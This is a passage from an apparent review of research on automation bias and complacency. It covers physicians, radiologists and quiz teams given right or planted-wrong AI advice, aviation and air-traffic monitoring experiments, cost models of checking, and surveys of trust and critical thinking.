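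Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Experience therefore gave some protection, but even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and presented them as the output of a new AI product. The study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of a helpful one.

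Advice from a language model is longer and more persuasive than a grade. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians received sound recommendations, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

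Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since half of the second group's advice was sound, the gap on the three flawed cases was probably nearer 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the figures include some physicians who never saw the errors.

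The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that physicians do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but not that they would have done better with none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment that compared 223 health professionals' decisions with and without AI advice. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

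A larger trial with the same basic design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a warning helps. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, plus a traffic-light signal for each case that combined ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians can evidently use a hint about which advice to doubt, although the traffic light was in effect a second opinion from other language models.

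*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, where researchers tested whether they could tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had none. They did little better than chance, which they take as evidence that the doctors were not copying the assessments. The result is weaker evidence about whether doctors catch errors, because if the chatbot's assessments were usually what a doctor would have written anyway, the notes would look alike even if doctors accepted every one.

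### When people ignore good advice

Other experiments have found that people make too little use of a machine that could have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that among 50 physicians, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who had only their usual resources. Some of that missed benefit may come from poor questions rather than rejected answers, because physicians who wrote their own questions may never have seen the model's best diagnosis.

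Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded both kinds of mistake among 23 experienced quiz players. They competed in teams, each with two AI teammates drawn from a pool of 16. For one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The AIs' wrong answers were their own mistakes rather than planted ones. Their accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80% on questions that writers had designed to be hard for both people and machines.

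Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AIs' answers and 81.7% of the time afterwards. Picking one of their AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. When a team was wrong at first and an AI had the right answer, the team missed it 3.9% of the time. When a team was right at first, an AI misled it 1.7% of the time. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

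That conclusion depends on which cases are counted. At least one AI agreed with the team in 604 of the 666 right first answers behind the 1.7% figure, so the team had little reason to change its mind. In the 62 cases where neither AI agreed, the team gave up its right answer 12.9% of the time. The 3.9% figure also includes many cases in which the team had no answer or only a guess, and so had no firm answer to give up.

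A fairer comparison includes only teams that were confident of their answer when no AI agreed with it. When those teams were wrong, they missed the right answer 8.3% of the time, and when they were right, they gave up their answer 8.9% of the time. Both rates are approximate, because the second comes from only 56 cases and the paper's breakdown adds up to more than its reported total of 1,440 answers. The rates are not evidence that either fault was more common when a person and a machine simply disagreed.

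In the same tournament, teams could also silence an AI that was answering questions on its own. They acted too late in 73% of these decisions, usually by a small margin, and too early in another 18%, by an average of nearly ten questions in a round of twenty.

Gor and colleagues also report that a 2025 review by Hemmer and others found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance across many systems, though much depended on context. Part of this may be due to how many opportunities people have to make each mistake. When a machine is more accurate than the people it advises, cases where only the machine is right outnumber cases where only the person is right, so people have more chances to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. They could make both mistakes at the same rate and still ignore good advice more often in total.

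### Why the results differ

A quiz player who can't think of an answer may still recognise it on sight. When the two AIs disagreed, or contradicted the team in different ways, players who revised their answer mostly used their own knowledge to choose, and were right about nine times in ten when they relied on it. In the reflection puzzles, by contrast, the wrong answer is the one that feels familiar. A doctor looking at a mammogram with a wrong grade is probably somewhere in between, because expertise helps but the right grade isn't something the doctor can simply recognise. The quiz players also saw their AIs perform over several rounds, and the rate at which they chose the right AI when the two disagreed rose from 27% to 75%.

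Checking also takes time, and its benefit depends on how often it finds an error. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches every error. Finding one error then takes four minutes on average if the machine is wrong half the time, but more than three hours if it is wrong once in a hundred times. People who stop checking a reliable machine may be making a reasonable choice for themselves, even if the rare error harms someone else. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

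People's confidence in their own answers affects both how often they reject right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. In the quiz tournament, teams that were confident and wrong missed an AI's right answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure. Unsure teams gave up a right answer 8.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% for confident teams. Mistakes are especially hard to correct when a machine agrees with them. When one AI supported a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team missed the right answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Studies of the same machine can therefore find mostly under-reliance among confident experts and mostly over-reliance among hesitant novices.

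### What explanations do

An explanation should help people catch errors by showing them where the reasoning goes wrong, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three explanation formats on 101 radiologists in the United States, who averaged more than 13 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from images and a short description. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

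Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. The gains were 5.0 points with the single diagnosis and 2.5 with the list, but either could be due to chance. When both GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave that wrong diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw the single diagnosis and 30.4% for those who saw the step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives is meant to stop doctors from settling on one diagnosis too early.

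The formats also differed in accuracy. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only its first choice. So the three groups saw different errors on different cases, and some radiologists might have made the same mistakes alone. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where advice could have mattered most, but better advice rather than better scrutiny may explain part of the 12-point gain.

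The quiz tournament may help explain why explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations and tested how well each predicted whether the AI was right and which explanation the players chose to follow. Whether an explanation contained quotation marks predicted the players' choice 70% of the time but was a weak sign of a right answer. How well the explanation reflected an understanding of the question, as rated by another language model, predicted correctness 76% of the time but had little to do with what players chose. Citing specific clues from the question was one of the few features that predicted both well. People can check such details against the case in front of them, whereas an explanation that merely looks scholarly makes any answer more acceptable.

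### Do laboratories plant too many errors?

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, as were the recommendations given to physicians in the two trials with planted errors. Few people would keep using a product with that error rate, so these experiments may exaggerate the danger.

Experiments that give wrong advice unusually often exaggerate the total harm it does. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot solved about 51% of puzzles overall, more than the 46% solved by people working alone. If the chatbot had been wrong on only 5% of puzzles and people had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 69%. Wrong advice would have lowered the share they solved by 0.7 percentage points instead of 7.

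Laboratory experiments probably underestimate how likely people are to accept any particular error. Someone who has already seen a machine fail has a reason to check its next answer. One quiz team silenced an AI right after it confidently answered "Willy Wonka" to a question about Christ, and the people who received feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment rejected twice as many wrong answers. Users of a product that is right 99 times in 100 rarely get such a warning. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that output becomes more convincing as systems improve, which may also make errors harder to spot. The underestimate may be small when participants never learn which answers were wrong, since people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment showed little sign of noticing the errors. None of these experiments varied only the share of errors, so they can't show how large the underestimate is.

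Both effects matter to an organisation that relies on a person to check a machine. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in every 100 cases and its user catches 60% of them, so eight get through. The maker then improves the tool until it makes only two errors in every 100 cases, and the user, who now seldom sees one, catches 20%. Only 1.6 errors now get through, but the user catches 0.4 instead of 12. If the tool returns to making 20 errors in every 100 cases and nobody notices, 16 will get through until the user becomes more careful.

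## Testing how well people monitor a system that rarely fails

When an autopilot or alarm system fails, it may stay silent or carry on as before, so the people monitoring it often have nothing to judge, unlike a doctor who gets wrong advice. To test whether people notice such failures, researchers have them supervise an automated task, make the automation fail at planned moments, and record how many failures people catch and how long they take.

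### The 1993 experiment

The best-known test is reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty non-pilots used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They manually kept a drifting marker on target and managed the aircraft's fuel, while a computer routine checked the engine gauges for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

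For some participants, the routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught 82% of the routine's failures when its reliability alternated, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly every failure, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

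The failures were therefore easy enough to see. Workload alone can't explain the 33% either, since participants with alternating reliability had the same two manual tasks. More likely, people whose automation had constant reliability soon formed an idea of how much attention the gauges needed and spent the rest on the marker and the fuel, where neglect shows at once. Alternating reliability would keep proving such an idea wrong. Later modelling of three experiments with 240 people fits this explanation. It suggests that people revise their estimate of a machine's reliability after each surprise, and do so faster when reliability has been changing, although individuals differ a good deal.

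Without automation, participants who monitored the gauges while doing the other two tasks detected over 70% of malfunctions, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). Detection fell to less than half that rate with steady automation but did not fall with alternating automation.

If the 33% applied equally at both constant levels, machine and person together would have caught about 92% of all malfunctions with the better routine (the machine's 87.5% plus a third of the remainder). With the worse routine, they would have caught about 71%, roughly what people managed by hand. So people who monitor a machine badly can still catch more malfunctions with it than they would by hand.

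Even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight. Gouraud and colleagues mention real systems that fail about once in 10 million hours of use. Nobody can reproduce that rate in a half-hour session, but researchers can make the automation fail only once or twice.

### One or two failures

Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had already tried this and found little sign of complacency. They had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours while 16 aircraft moved along two flight paths. The students had 90 seconds to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half of them had a computer aid that flagged these pairs. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, one early in the session and one near the end. The researchers had warned the students that it would miss a few.

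The aided students caught 35 out of a possible 40 on the two pairs that the aid missed, and the unaided students caught 36. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to do worse. The only clear difference was on the first failure, which the aided students took 28.2 seconds to find and the unaided students took 14.1. By the end of the session the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

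This result is compatible with the 1993 experiment, in which people also monitored well when they had nothing else to do. The 90-second limit also matters, because someone who checks the screen half as often as before will take longer to find a pair but will usually still find it in time. Detection time is therefore a more sensitive measure than the share of failures caught.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. All the misses came in the last half hour, when 5 of the 20 aided students and 4 of the 20 unaided students missed the pair. These results are consistent with the aid raising the miss rate by as much as 30 percentage points or lowering it by as much as 20.

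The unaided group makes the study useful because its members also got slower over the two hours and missed pairs near the end, which shows that long watching dulls attention even without automation. Gouraud and colleagues also describe an experiment by Manly and others in which people were more likely to miss a signal the less often it occurred. Researchers who find that people miss a machine's rare failures therefore need to compare them with people who look for equally rare events by hand. Without that comparison, they may attribute misses to automation that boredom would have caused anyway.

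In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had an automated system fail once in a half-hour session. Only about half the participants noticed, and fewer noticed a late failure than an early one.

Single-failure experiments are closer to real life, but they give only one observation per person, because anyone who has seen the machine fail is on guard afterwards. If 10 of 20 people catch a failure, the true detection rate could be from about 30% to 70%. An experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of showing that a design change raises detection from 50% to 60%.

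People may also notice a failure and not respond to it. In a driving-simulator experiment from 1999, 20 people rode in a car that controlled its own speed and followed the car in front at a distance of either one second or a quarter of a second. At one point the system failed, and the driver had to take over to avoid coming within ten centimetres of the car ahead. Only half of the participants took over, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of complacency. But the participants rated this emergency as the riskiest part of the experiment, so some of those who did nothing probably saw the danger. They may have expected the car to brake, or hesitated to interfere. Researchers can't distinguish these people from drivers who weren't looking if they record only whether someone took over.

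### The effects of workload and reliability

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review of these experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias by attention. They conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People attend to the manual tasks because the automated one usually goes well without them. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. On this account, a person who accepts a decision aid's advice without looking at the evidence behind it is also saving attention for something else. Complacency and automation bias overlap, and personal habits, the situation and the design of the machine all contribute to them.

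Later work supports the part about workload more clearly than any simple rule about reliability. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people watch three automated displays at once that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. People caught fewer failures when their workload was high. But they caught about the same share on all three displays, and eye tracking showed they divided their attention about equally. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who monitor several displays tend to trust the system as a whole instead of judging each display separately.

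The 1993 figures of 33% and 82% compare steady reliability with changing reliability, so they don't show that people monitor worse the more reliable a machine is. In Foroughi's study, the reliability of each display was steady, but each participant saw all three reliability levels together and may not have been able to tell which display had which level. Whether detection falls as reliability rises may depend on whether people can learn how reliable each part of a system is.

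The kind of failure made a larger difference. Foroughi and colleagues found that people overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to the error, whereas people can only discover a miss by checking places the automation hasn't flagged.

An air-traffic simulation reported in 2025 shows how much such prompts matter. Its 192 participants worked with automation that failed once. One type highlighted aircraft on course to collide or come close to it, and left people to decide what to do. Another resolved the conflicts itself. Some participants had only one type, and others had both.

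| Automation provided | What failed | Miss rate compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, people also noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had never had it. If the four groups were equal in size, the 8-point benefit from working highlighting amounts to about four people and the 42-point harm from failed highlighting to about 20, so the harm is much better established. Failed highlighting produced the worst result even though highlighting was the automation that did the least. People who had highlights had apparently stopped looking for conflicts elsewhere on the screen.

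### The 70% threshold

Researchers often cite a rough threshold of 70% reliability. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, put it at 70–75%, citing Wickens and Dixon, and write that below that level people may do worse with automation than without it. The threshold doesn't mark the point where people begin to monitor badly. In the 1993 experiment, people missed two-thirds of the failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, even though one of the two constant levels tested was well below 70%.

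Tests of decision aids broadly agree with a threshold somewhere in this region. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable, and found that the two more reliable aids improved people's ability to tell signals from noise. Zhang and colleagues had 36 students classify shapes and found that an aid that was right half the time made them slower than they were alone, while an aid that was right 82% of the time made no clear difference to their speed. Before this analysis, the researchers removed four students who were wrong on most of the difficult shapes whenever the 82% aid was wrong. They took these errors as a sign that the students weren't engaged, but the errors could equally be a sign of heavy over-reliance. If so, the results describe only the people who relied on the aid less.

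No single reliability threshold can apply to every task. An aid that is right 75% of the time can help a lot if the person using it would be right 55% of the time alone, but it can help only a little if that person would be right 95% of the time, unless they can tell when to ignore it.

### Recording where people look

People can miss a failure for many reasons, so some researchers measure checking directly. Eye trackers record which display a person looks at, for how long, and how soon they look again. Software can record when a person opens the raw data behind a machine's conclusion. Gouraud and colleagues cite several eye-tracking studies in which people looked at raw information less often with automation than when they did the task by hand. One of these is Bagheri and Jamieson's replication of the 1993 experiment.

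The effect of checking less often depends on how long a failure stays visible. Suppose a gauge goes wrong for 20 seconds. Someone who looks at it every 20 seconds will see every failure, while someone who looks once a minute will see about a third of them. If the gauge stays wrong for 90 seconds, both will see every failure, but the second person will be slower to notice. An experimenter can therefore make the same habits look harmless or dangerous by changing how long the failures last.

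People may also look straight at their instruments without noticing what they show, because their minds can wander. Gouraud and colleagues cite estimates that this happens between 24% and 60% of the time. They also describe a flight-simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots thought about unrelated matters more often when the automation was doing more and they were not interacting with it.

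A later paper, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018), tested whether reliable automation makes people's minds wander more. Sixteen employees of a French aerospace laboratory supervised an autopilot that steered an unmanned aircraft around 67 groups of obstacles. The autopilot chose the wrong side 27 times in one session and five times in the other. About every two minutes, a second screen asked participants what they had been thinking about.

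Participants reported unrelated thoughts in 30% of their answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. These thoughts were not clearly more common with the reliable autopilot, although participants trusted it more and found it less demanding. With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that time spent watching may matter more than confidence in the machine. When their minds wandered, participants had smaller pupils and reported less mental effort, both signs that they were less engaged in the task.

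Whether mind wandering causes complacency is unclear. In their earlier review, Gouraud and colleagues suggest that people who see no need to watch a machine may have attention to spare for other thoughts. They also allow that the mind may wander first, and that the person then becomes more easily satisfied that all is well. To tell which happens first, researchers would need to ask people about their thoughts and record their checks of the machine over the same period.

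Researchers could adapt these methods to study people who supervise AI agents. Many of these people do other work while an agent runs, much like the participants in the 1993 experiment who missed most failures. A person can see at a glance that a gauge is in the wrong position, but finding an error in an agent's code or report may take several minutes of careful reading. Researchers would therefore need to plant errors of known difficulty and record how long people spent on the parts that contained them. A control group should review the same output believing that a colleague wrote it, since people also skim one another's work.

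### How much checking is enough

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Even an optimal monitor, who divides attention sensibly between several tasks, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. On their view, a person is complacent only if they check less often than an optimal monitor would.

SKYbrary's *Complacency*, a reference page on aviation safety, adds that noticing a signal depends on how clearly it stands out and how much evidence the person wants before reacting. A person could look at a display as often as they should and still miss a faint signal. That would be a failure of detection, and changing how often they look might not fix it.

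For a series of separate items, such as invoices that a program has processed, the optimum is easy to work out. Checking an item is worthwhile when

failure rate × chance that the check detects a failure × loss from an undetected failure > cost of a check

Suppose an undetected failure costs $500, a check finds 90% of failures, and each check costs $1. If the program is 99% reliable, a check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.50, so every item is worth checking. At 99.9% reliability, a check saves only $0.45, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is about 99.8%. By this calculation, someone using a 99.9% reliable program is right to check nothing, even though they will miss every failure.

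Suppose the person checking would suffer only a tenth of the loss. At 99% reliability, a check is then worth 4.5 to everyone together but only 0.45 to that person, which is less than it costs. An employer could call skipping the check complacency, but telling the person to concentrate harder would not remove the conflict between their interest and the group's.

The formula assumes that the failure rate is known and doesn't change. But people learn the rate partly by checking, so a check can be worth making for the information it gives even when the losses it prevents don't justify it. Suppose the program's reliability slips from 99.9% to 99%. Someone who has stopped checking will not find out until the losses appear. Someone who still checks one item in ten will catch a failure only about once in every 1,100 items, but that still gives some warning. The formula also assumes that failures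 are independent. If one fault can spoil a thousand items in a row, an occasional check is worth far more than its calculated value.

The optimum is harder to define when someone has to divide attention between several changing displays. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to define it in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds the way with the lowest penalty. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, people with steady, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others, but became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with the idea that complacency caused the participants' poor monitoring.

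That conclusion holds if complacency is defined as something that grows as people get used to a machine. It is less convincing if complacency only means checking less than one should, because people can improve and still fall short. The model also implies that the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas in the invoice example it is best to check everything at one level of reliability and nothing at another. The optimum evidently depends on the costs the researcher assumes, and reasonable people could choose different ones.

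A more reliable system can lead to less harm even when users catch a smaller share of its failures, because there are fewer failures to catch. Over 10,000 items, a system that is 90% reliable fails 1,000 times, and a user who catches 80% of those failures misses 200. A version that is 99% reliable fails 100 times, so a user who catches only 30% misses 70, and even a user who checks nothing misses only 100.

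Two things could reverse this. If the improvement removed mostly trivial errors, the 70 remaining failures might do more than about three times as much damage on average as the earlier 200, and the total damage would rise. The organisation might also respond by using the system more. With 30,000 items instead of 10,000, the better version would let through 210 failures, slightly more than the old one. We can't tell from detection figures alone whether either has happened, so a study of monitoring should also report how often the system failed, how much damage each missed failure did, and how much work the system did.

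### The dispute over "folk models"

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, a familiar idea that people mistake for a scientific explanation. Their first objection is that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts. For example, SKYbrary lists definitions from the literature that include "overconfidence", "self-satisfaction" and "low index of suspicion", each of which needs as much explaining as "complacency" does.

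Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that nobody can prove such an explanation wrong. If an investigator concludes that a pilot was complacent because the pilot missed a warning, and then blames the missed warning on complacency, no evidence could count against the claim. People also easily apply a vague term to situations it was never meant for. Aerossurance's *Complacency* collects investigations that applied the word to a helicopter crew's decision to continue a difficult night flight, a miscalculated take-off and the safety arrangements at a parachuting event. None of these is mainly about watching a machine. Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers pay less attention to states of mind, which they can only infer, and more to what people do.

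In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three other concepts that the critics had attacked, namely trust, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next). They argued that these concepts are distinct from performance, and cited many experiments that measure them through behaviour, bodily signs and people's own ratings. On their account, the charge of circularity fails because a researcher can find that workload is high without first seeing someone make a mistake. Their argument doesn't settle the matter for complacency, which needs its own measure that doesn't depend on missed failures.

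The experiments hold up fairly well against the criticism because they measured what people did. People with competing tasks missed more failures when a machine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied, whether or not that is called complacency. The 1993 experiment could also have come out differently. If complacency were just contentment with a machine that seems to work, people who had only the gauges to watch should have shown it too, but they didn't. This result counts against that explanation and supports one based on competition for attention.

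Researchers can also test a claim of complacency by stating how often people should check the system, recording how often they do, and only then introducing a failure. If people who check too little are no more likely to miss the failure than people who check enough, insufficient checking does not explain the misses. If they are more likely to miss it, the researchers still have to find out why those people checked too little. They may have trusted the system too much, had too much else to do, or decided that the checks weren't worth the effort.

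The standard also needs justifying. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, a wider criticism of their field, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that work as planners imagine it always differs from work as people do it, and that people often keep a system running by departing from its written procedures. A rule about checking may also not fit the work as people do it. For example, a rule that requires a three-second look at each of six displays every 15 seconds demands 18 seconds of looking in every 15, so everyone who works under it will count as complacent.

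## Asking people about their trust and dependence

Planting errors or tracking people's eyes takes time and equipment, and few hospitals or offices would allow it during ordinary work. Asking people questions is much easier, but some answers are more reliable than others. People know best whether they trust a machine or worry about it. They are less reliable about how often they check it, because they have to remember and may want to sound careful. They are probably least reliable about how well they would do without it, since many have not worked without it for some time.

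### A questionnaire about complacency

In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published a questionnaire meant to identify people who generally tend to watch machines too little. Many of its statements were about trust in particular devices, such as cash machines and video recorders, some of which have since become rare. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) introduced a replacement, the AICP-R, which has ten statements and names no device. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

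Merritt and colleagues tested it on 500 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and removed 25 whose answers looked careless or were extreme outliers. They used a random half of the remaining 475 to group statements that people tended to answer in the same way, then confirmed the grouping in the other half.

The statements formed two groups of five. "Alleviating Workload" covers handing work to automation, with statements such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload". "Monitoring" covers watching the automation, with statements such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time". A high Monitoring score means that a person is less willing to watch the automation, though one sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this.

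Scores on the two groups of statements had a correlation of only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People who readily hand over work are therefore about as willing as others to check it, so a single total for all ten statements would mix two different attitudes.

To test whether the scores predicted complacency, Merritt and colleagues asked the same people to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would monitor the automation in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or flying a full passenger jet on autopilot.

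| Questionnaire | Correlation with general trust in machines | Correlation with intended monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 scale (12 of its 16 statements) | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Alleviating Workload | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Monitoring | 0.16 | −0.38 |

Only the Monitoring score was clearly related to how much people said they would watch. The relationship is modest. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of people in the half least willing to watch would also be in the half that intends to monitor least, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. (The paper's abstract gives the correlation as −0.42, but that figure is a regression weight.)

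This result relates people's answers on the scale to their other answers, not to their behaviour. People who have just agreed that monitoring is a waste of time will probably not say, a few minutes later, that they intend to do much of it. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale against eye tracking or the time people take to notice a failure.

Average agreement depended heavily on how a statement was worded. Respondents largely agreed that they should pay attention to an aid's performance (4.0 out of 5), but were less sure that they would watch carefully for errors when they had a lot to do (about 3.3). An employer who asked only the first question would get a more favorable impression of the staff than one who asked both.

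The scale also has no standard for how much checking is enough, so a high score indicates a preference for less checking, which may or may not be complacency.

### Why trust can change without reliance

People's trust in a program can change without changing how much they rely on it. Suppose a clerk gets 70% of cases right alone and follows a program whenever it seems likely to do better. If a run of errors lowers the clerk's estimate of the program's accuracy from 95% to 80%, a trust questionnaire should detect the drop, but the clerk will go on following the program as before. A smaller drop, from 75% to 65%, would make the clerk stop following it. Reliance can also change while trust stays the same, for example when a deadline leaves no time to check.

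In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), trust ratings did not follow a large change in an automated assistant's reliability. Eighty online workers judged whether each of 300 images contained more orange or more blue, with advice from the assistant. Its reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants learned the right answer after every image, and after every ten they marked on a line how strongly they agreed that they could trust the assistant.

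Trust stayed roughly level in both groups, even though one assistant ended up no more accurate than chance. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, which would not have happened if they had ignored it. Holland and Neyedli infer that people relied on it throughout, but they did not count how often people followed its advice. Accuracy could have fallen with the assistant's reliability even if people had begun to follow it somewhat less.

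The group that started with a reliable assistant reported more trust throughout the experiment, and its accuracy followed the assistant's more closely, which suggests that it relied on the assistant more. The trust ratings reflected this difference between the groups but did not reflect changes within them. A company that surveys its staff about trust every year to find out whether they have adjusted to a worse version of a tool could also miss the change.

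Researchers can't infer people's trust in a system from their behaviour. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) notes that no single level of trust corresponds to a given amount of reliance.

### What 319 workers said about their own thinking

Questions about a particular task may reveal more than questions about machines in general. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people to describe three occasions when they had used generative AI at work. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only fluent English speakers who used such tools at work at least once a week. About 72% of the participants were under 35.

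After removing vague or duplicate answers, the researchers had 936 examples. For each one, the workers said whether they had thought critically, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the AI's ability to do the task, their own ability to do it, and their ability to evaluate the result. They reported critical thinking in 555 examples, or 59%.

Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds that people reported thinking critically. If the chance of such a report was 60%, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability was associated with about 30% higher odds. General trust in generative AI, measured by a separate questionnaire, had no clear relationship with reported critical thinking after the analysis accounted for confidence in the particular task.

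These results come from comparing tasks and people at one time, so they can't show that confidence causes people to think less, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Workers may be confident because the task is easy and the AI does it well, in which case less scrutiny could be sensible. Less checking could also make people more confident, since people who don't check an AI's work find few of its mistakes and have little reason to lose confidence.

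The 59% is also hard to interpret because there is no matching figure for the same workers doing similar tasks without AI. They might have reported critical thinking in 59% of those too. The workers also chose which occasions to describe, and a memorable success or failure may come to mind more easily than a routine email. Lee and colleagues showed them examples of critical thinking beforehand, such as checking the tone of an email, which helped them understand the question but may also have made some more likely to answer yes.

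The survey did ask workers to compare their effort with and without AI. In 55% to 79% of examples, depending on the kind of thinking, they said that AI had reduced the effort. But Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused less effort in doing the task with less effort in thinking critically about it. Someone who saves an hour of typing may report that evaluating the work took less effort, even if they evaluated it just as carefully.

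None of this measured whether anyone's ability had declined. Yet the headline of Berger's *AI might already be warping our brains* (2025), published in Fortune, presented "atrophied and unprepared" as the study's warning about people's judgement. Those words come from the paper's introduction, where Lee and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's 1983 argument.

### Confidence over six months

Repeating a survey can show whether people's answers change, provided the same people respond each time. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers. Some people dropped out between waves and others joined.

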